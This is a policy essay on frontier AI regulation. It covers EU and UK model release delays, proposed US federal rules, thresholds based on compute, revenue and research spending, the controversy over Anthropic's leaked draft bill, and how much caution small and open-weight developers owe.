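Opponents of strict rules often warn that developers will keep their best models out of markets with such rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, tests this claim against 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

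The report tentatively gives regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The regulation was mostly data protection law, particularly the rules on training with personal data. It affected products involving images, sound or video more than text products. Britain has similar privacy law but had fewer delays, which the report attributes to less aggressive enforcement and quicker guidance. That suggests uncertainty about a rule can delay a release as much as the rule itself.

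The practical loss was often small. Only one model was late in the EU while it ranked as the world's most capable. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European software developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. Delays became rarer, and no public release in the first five months of 2026 came late to either market.

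The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This offers limited reassurance because the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The report also relies on public sources for the causes of delays, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator.

The method can't detect a delay that affects every country equally. If a developer held a model back worldwide for six months to meet European safety rules, the study would record no European delay. Its results are good evidence that privacy rules sometimes limit Europeans' access, but they provide little evidence about whether safety rules make developers wait. The report suggests that American national security policy may now be the bigger obstacle for Europeans, since the export controls cut off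 their access to Fable too.

### The law Amodei wants

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds growing agreement among lawmakers on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and says a possible federal bill is drawing on the state laws. Amodei wants Congress to go much further. Mowshowitz lists the five elements that Amodei thinks any effective law needs:

| Element | Closest existing rule |
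|---|---|
| Risk assessments | SB 53's frameworks and the EU's assessment duty |
| Testing and auditing | Illinois's compliance audits, from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | None in these laws |
| A speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, including a waiting period | None in these laws |
| Pacing the frontier, by tying further progress to safety | The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model |

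The biggest change would be to let the government block a frontier model's training, internal use or release. The Commission's powers mostly apply once a model is on the market, and none of the three states has a comparable power at any stage.

Fable's suspension showed that the government can already stop a model, which is a reason to write that power into law, even for people who distrust regulators. A statute could require the government to publish its standard, give reasons within a fixed time and let the company appeal. The statute could also cover open-weight models, which export controls can do little about once the weights are on the internet.

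Amodei opposes broad "preemption", a federal ban on state laws in the same area. He wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let a state restore the ban that New York dropped. Mowshowitz agrees, though he would accept a single national rule on more ordinary matters such as labelling AI content. Companies would probably prefer one set of rules, but the three state laws are similar enough that complying with all of them is not yet much harder than complying with one.

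Both men also want to keep ordinary liability for harm. A company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for its share of the damage, even if it had followed every AI regulation. That duty has no compute or revenue threshold, so it could apply to the open-weight start-up and the adapter as well as the large laboratory. But neither start-up could pay for a catastrophe, and Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone is not enough.

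## Do small developers owe less caution?

A start-up can cause a catastrophe that it could never pay for, so lawmakers have to decide what to require of it before release. Rules based on company size use one number, such as revenue, to judge both how dangerous a release is and how much testing, paperwork and auditing the developer can bear. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford but a much worse guide to danger, because a company with $40 million in sales may have a harmless model or one that can help a novice make a pathogen.

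### Why large developers should do more

Large developers usually reach new abilities first, before anyone has a defence. When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, for example, software companies hadn't yet repaired the flaws it could exploit. A company that builds an equally capable model a year later can use existing tests and learn from known jailbreaks. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic also argued that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

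Large developers also serve more people. An agent that wrongly deletes files will destroy far more files with 100 million users than with 10,000. The number of users matters most for accidents and much less for terrorism, because one customer is enough to carry out an attack.

When AI does AI research, a developer's size adds to the danger. A laboratory with a million chips can have thousands of copies of a model work on its successor, while a start-up with the same model might manage only 50. Waiting periods and caps on research computing therefore make most sense for the companies with the most chips.

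The other reasons are financial. Many compliance costs are roughly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. In a hypothetical case where lawyers, safety staff and an auditor cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on compliance, and a laboratory with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. Good estimates for frontier AI rules are scarce, but financial auditing shows the same pattern. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American accounting rules, the Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion.

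Costs like these can drive out small firms and leave a few companies with most of the powerful AI, which is one of the dangers caution is supposed to reduce. Forkast raises this objection to Amodei's call for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, arguing that expensive compliance favours established companies.

### How California arrived at $500 million

California's legislators first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

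SB 53 began in 2025 with a computing threshold and no revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis, explains that the committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". That reason concerns burden, and the July bill dealt with danger separately. If the state's Attorney General found that developers with lower revenue, or ones far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to promptly send the legislature a proposal, but he could not extend the law to them himself.

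By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for yearly audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the Attorney General's role with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Companies between the two thresholds kept only the basic duties.

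The $100 million threshold has a sensible reason behind it, but raising it is harder to defend on the same grounds. By the time it was raised, a company with $300 million in revenue could follow the law more cheaply than in July. At the invented figure of $2 million a year, compliance would cost that company less than 1% of its revenue. Raising the threshold may still have been worthwhile if the bill would otherwise have failed, but that wouldn't mean such a company can't afford a safety framework or that its models are less dangerous.

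### Danger depends on the model

The earlier calculation of biological risk did not depend on the developer's revenue. Having few customers is little reassurance either, because attackers can look for the weakest safeguards. Suppose 20 attackers a year can choose between a large laboratory that stops 99% of them and a start-up with an equally capable model that stops 50%. If they all choose the start-up instead of the laboratory, the expected number who get help each year rises from 0.2 to 10.

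A start-up may also soon be able to afford capabilities that are dangerous today. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

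Those are costs of using a model, and they may fall faster than the cost of training one. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of about three each year. The table applies both rates to a model that costs $1 billion to train.

| Years later | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year |
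|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333 million | $77 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $5.9 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $455,000 |

The right-hand column is only an illustration. But even at the slower rate, the cost of a frontier model falls within three years to what a well-funded start-up can afford, without counting any fall in chip prices.

Copying can be faster. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, or download open weights and adapt them for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Quartz (2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, approached the performance of American frontier models at lower cost. Once such weights are public, what people can do with them doesn't depend on the developer's size.

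### Rules for models and rules for companies

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made a well-known case for regulating companies instead of individual models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They would apply the rules to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They point out that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms build them.

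Their approach has advantages. Many of the dangers come from how a company works, including how it protects its weights and what its staff do with unreleased models. A rule about companies can cover these dangers before any particular model crosses a threshold. It also covers well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product and would have fallen below a revenue threshold.

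But the approach works only while dangerous abilities are expensive to develop. A spending threshold of $1 billion would cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but miss one that reproduces it three years later for $37 million.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that computing thresholds may not last, because new model designs train more efficiently. Over time, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models because chips get cheaper, and it can miss dangerous models because training methods improve.

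A regulator could decide which models to cover by testing their abilities directly, but a developer would then have to test its model to learn whether the rules required testing. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests using computing power as the initial filter, then adding capability tests, exemptions and different levels of duty.

| What brings a developer under the rules | Most useful for | What it misses |
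|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Telling developers before training that they must test | Efficient models and adapted copies |
| Revenue | Sparing small firms fixed costs | Rich laboratories without sales, and small firms with dangerous models |
| Research spending | Security and internal use at leading companies | Cheap reproductions |
| Tested abilities | Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Dangers that nobody has thought to test for |

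### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic (2026) combined several of these triggers in its June proposals for Congress, the *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover a company that built models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models might need less computing power in future and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

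Anthropic later turned some of these ideas into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks did think some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

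Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, arguing that richer laboratories can absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article notes that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold. He gives no figure for the costs in the remarks it reports.

Sacks has a point that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would, on its own, catch many companies far behind the frontier. If 10^22 FLOP costs tens of thousands of dollars in chip rental, 10^25 costs tens of millions, which a start-up with good investors can raise. But if a law also kept the June framework's conditions on revenue and spending, the start-up with $40 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

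*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. Liability can treat every company alike, but it gives small companies a weaker reason to be careful. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A laboratory that could pay in full faces an expected cost of $10 million. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $50,000. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover the risk.

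Safety advocates had separate complaints about the draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. No other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced in July. He has four main objections:

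- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit.
- The court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, with no matching instruction about the harm from leaving it available.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

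Hashim does prefer the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would rewrite the part on state laws, which he called "not precise enough" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He wanted states to keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking a model, because the government could abuse that power, but agreed that the test mustn't be so hard to meet that officials never use the power. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the draft's risk thresholds, which came from California law.

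Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied, because he thinks some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible and the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. That order is better for open weights, because a court ruling a week after publication comes too late. A quick hearing beforehand is less risky for a model that the developer runs as a service, and the suspension of Fable 5 shows why a company might want one.

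Sacks thinks the draft bill would cover too many companies, and the safety advocates think it would give the government too little power. Congress could address both objections by covering fewer companies and taking stronger powers over them, but this would still leave out the small developer with a dangerous model. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. If Congress did that while exempting small developers from the federal rules, the open-weight start-up could be freed from even the basic duties it has in California.

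In a post on X archived by The Code, someone writing for Anthropic argues that the company tries to slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. For example, Anthropic has asked for tougher government tests of frontier models than of models behind the frontier. The post exaggerates one piece of evidence by saying SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

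### Reaching a new ability and copying an old one

Easier tests for developers behind the frontier are reasonable if the main worry is that a model will have unexpected abilities or faults. Nobody knows what a frontier model will be able to do, but a model that matches last year's best is likely to have similar strengths and faults. Its developer therefore needs fewer new tests, and can run the existing ones for much less than they cost to invent.

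But criminals may still lack an ability that developers already have. The public can use Fable, for instance, but not the unrestricted hacking skills of Mythos. A start-up that reproduced those skills and published the weights would not have invented anything, but it would give attackers an ability that Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept from them.

Suppose 20 attackers a year would use a certain ability, and each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if given unrestricted access. Suppose also that each guarded model's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, independently of other models' safeguards.

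| Release | Added risk of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| First developer, with safeguards | 1 in 5,000 |
| Follower, with equally good safeguards | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Follower, as open weights without safeguards | About 1 in 50 |
| Another developer, after those open weights exist | Almost none |

The follower that publishes its model's weights adds about 100 times as much risk as the company that discovered the ability. A follower should therefore compare its model with what attackers can already use freely, rather than with the best model anyone has built. It owes the same caution as the first developer unless unguarded open models already offer the same help, in which case it owes little more than the standard tests and an honest account of the results.

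Like any test of marginal risk, this comparison needs a fixed baseline. Defenders may still need time after an ability becomes familiar, as the slow repair of open-source software since Project Glasswing shows.

The first developer can expect others to copy its work, so it has a duty to warn defenders and share its tests as well as guard its own model. Once defenders have been warned and the tests shared, a later developer of any size can meet the same standard with less work.

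### The same duty with different procedures

One compromise is to forbid every developer from releasing a dangerous model, but to vary the paperwork, audits and outside help with the developer's size. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar with drug companies. It can waive the application fee, which was more than $4 million in 2025, for a small company's first drug, but the drug must meet the same standards of safety and effectiveness as a large company's.

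Every developer has to do some testing, because an equal duty would mean little if a small developer could meet it by never looking for danger. Tests of the model, such as whether it can help make a pathogen, should depend on how capable it is and whether the developer can withdraw it. Requirements for evidence about the company, such as published frameworks, internal audit teams and quarterly reports, can depend on the company's size, because a firm of 30 people has less internal activity to report.

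Applied to the three invented developers from the discussion of the law, the compromise might look like this:

| | Large laboratory | Open-weight start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to release a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests | Standard tests, plus new ones for new abilities | Standard tests, including on versions retrained to do harm | The start-up's results, plus its own tests if it adds dangerous abilities |
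| Outside check before release | Yes | Yes, with public help, because it can't recall the weights | Only if tests find a dangerous ability |
| Published framework and yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| Reports on internal use | Regular | Serious incidents only | Serious incidents only |

The start-up can hardly claim that it can't afford precautions. At the chip prices used for the adapter, training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A red team that worked 1,000 hours at $300 an hour would add $300,000, or roughly a thousandth of that. Safeguards and monitoring would cost more, but much of that cost grows with use, so a company with few customers would pay less.

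Shared tests would reduce testing costs further, because a test like the UK's Zero Energy network takes a long time to build but is cheap to run. A government could run such tests for small developers and keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers. Anthropic's framework suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would also make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

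The adapter has a much stronger case for relief, because a $300,000 red team would cost several times as much as its whole project. It would be cheaper to test the original model before adapters start working with it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result still fell short of its High capability threshold. If a start-up did the same and its model stayed within safe limits, thousands of adapters could rely on that work. An adapter that then trained the model on, say, detailed virology data would need its own tests, because the start-up's wouldn't cover that change.

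An equal duty would still hurt small companies more when a model fails. Anthropic can sell an older model while it repairs a new one, but a start-up with a single product might go bankrupt. That is a serious cost, but it doesn't give the start-up the right to put strangers at risk. The start-up could still earn something from its work, for example by keeping the weights private and licensing the model to a larger company that already has filters and monitoring.

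Enforcement is the weakest part of the compromise. Fines come too late once weights are public, so regulators would need the power to stop publication beforehand. They could learn about large training runs from the companies that rent out chips. But they would rarely notice a developer adapting an existing model on a few rented machines, and American law is hard to enforce against a developer that publishes weights from another country. In its framework, Anthropic therefore also asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Vaccine stockpiles and repaired software would protect people from a small developer's model even if nobody knew the developer existed.
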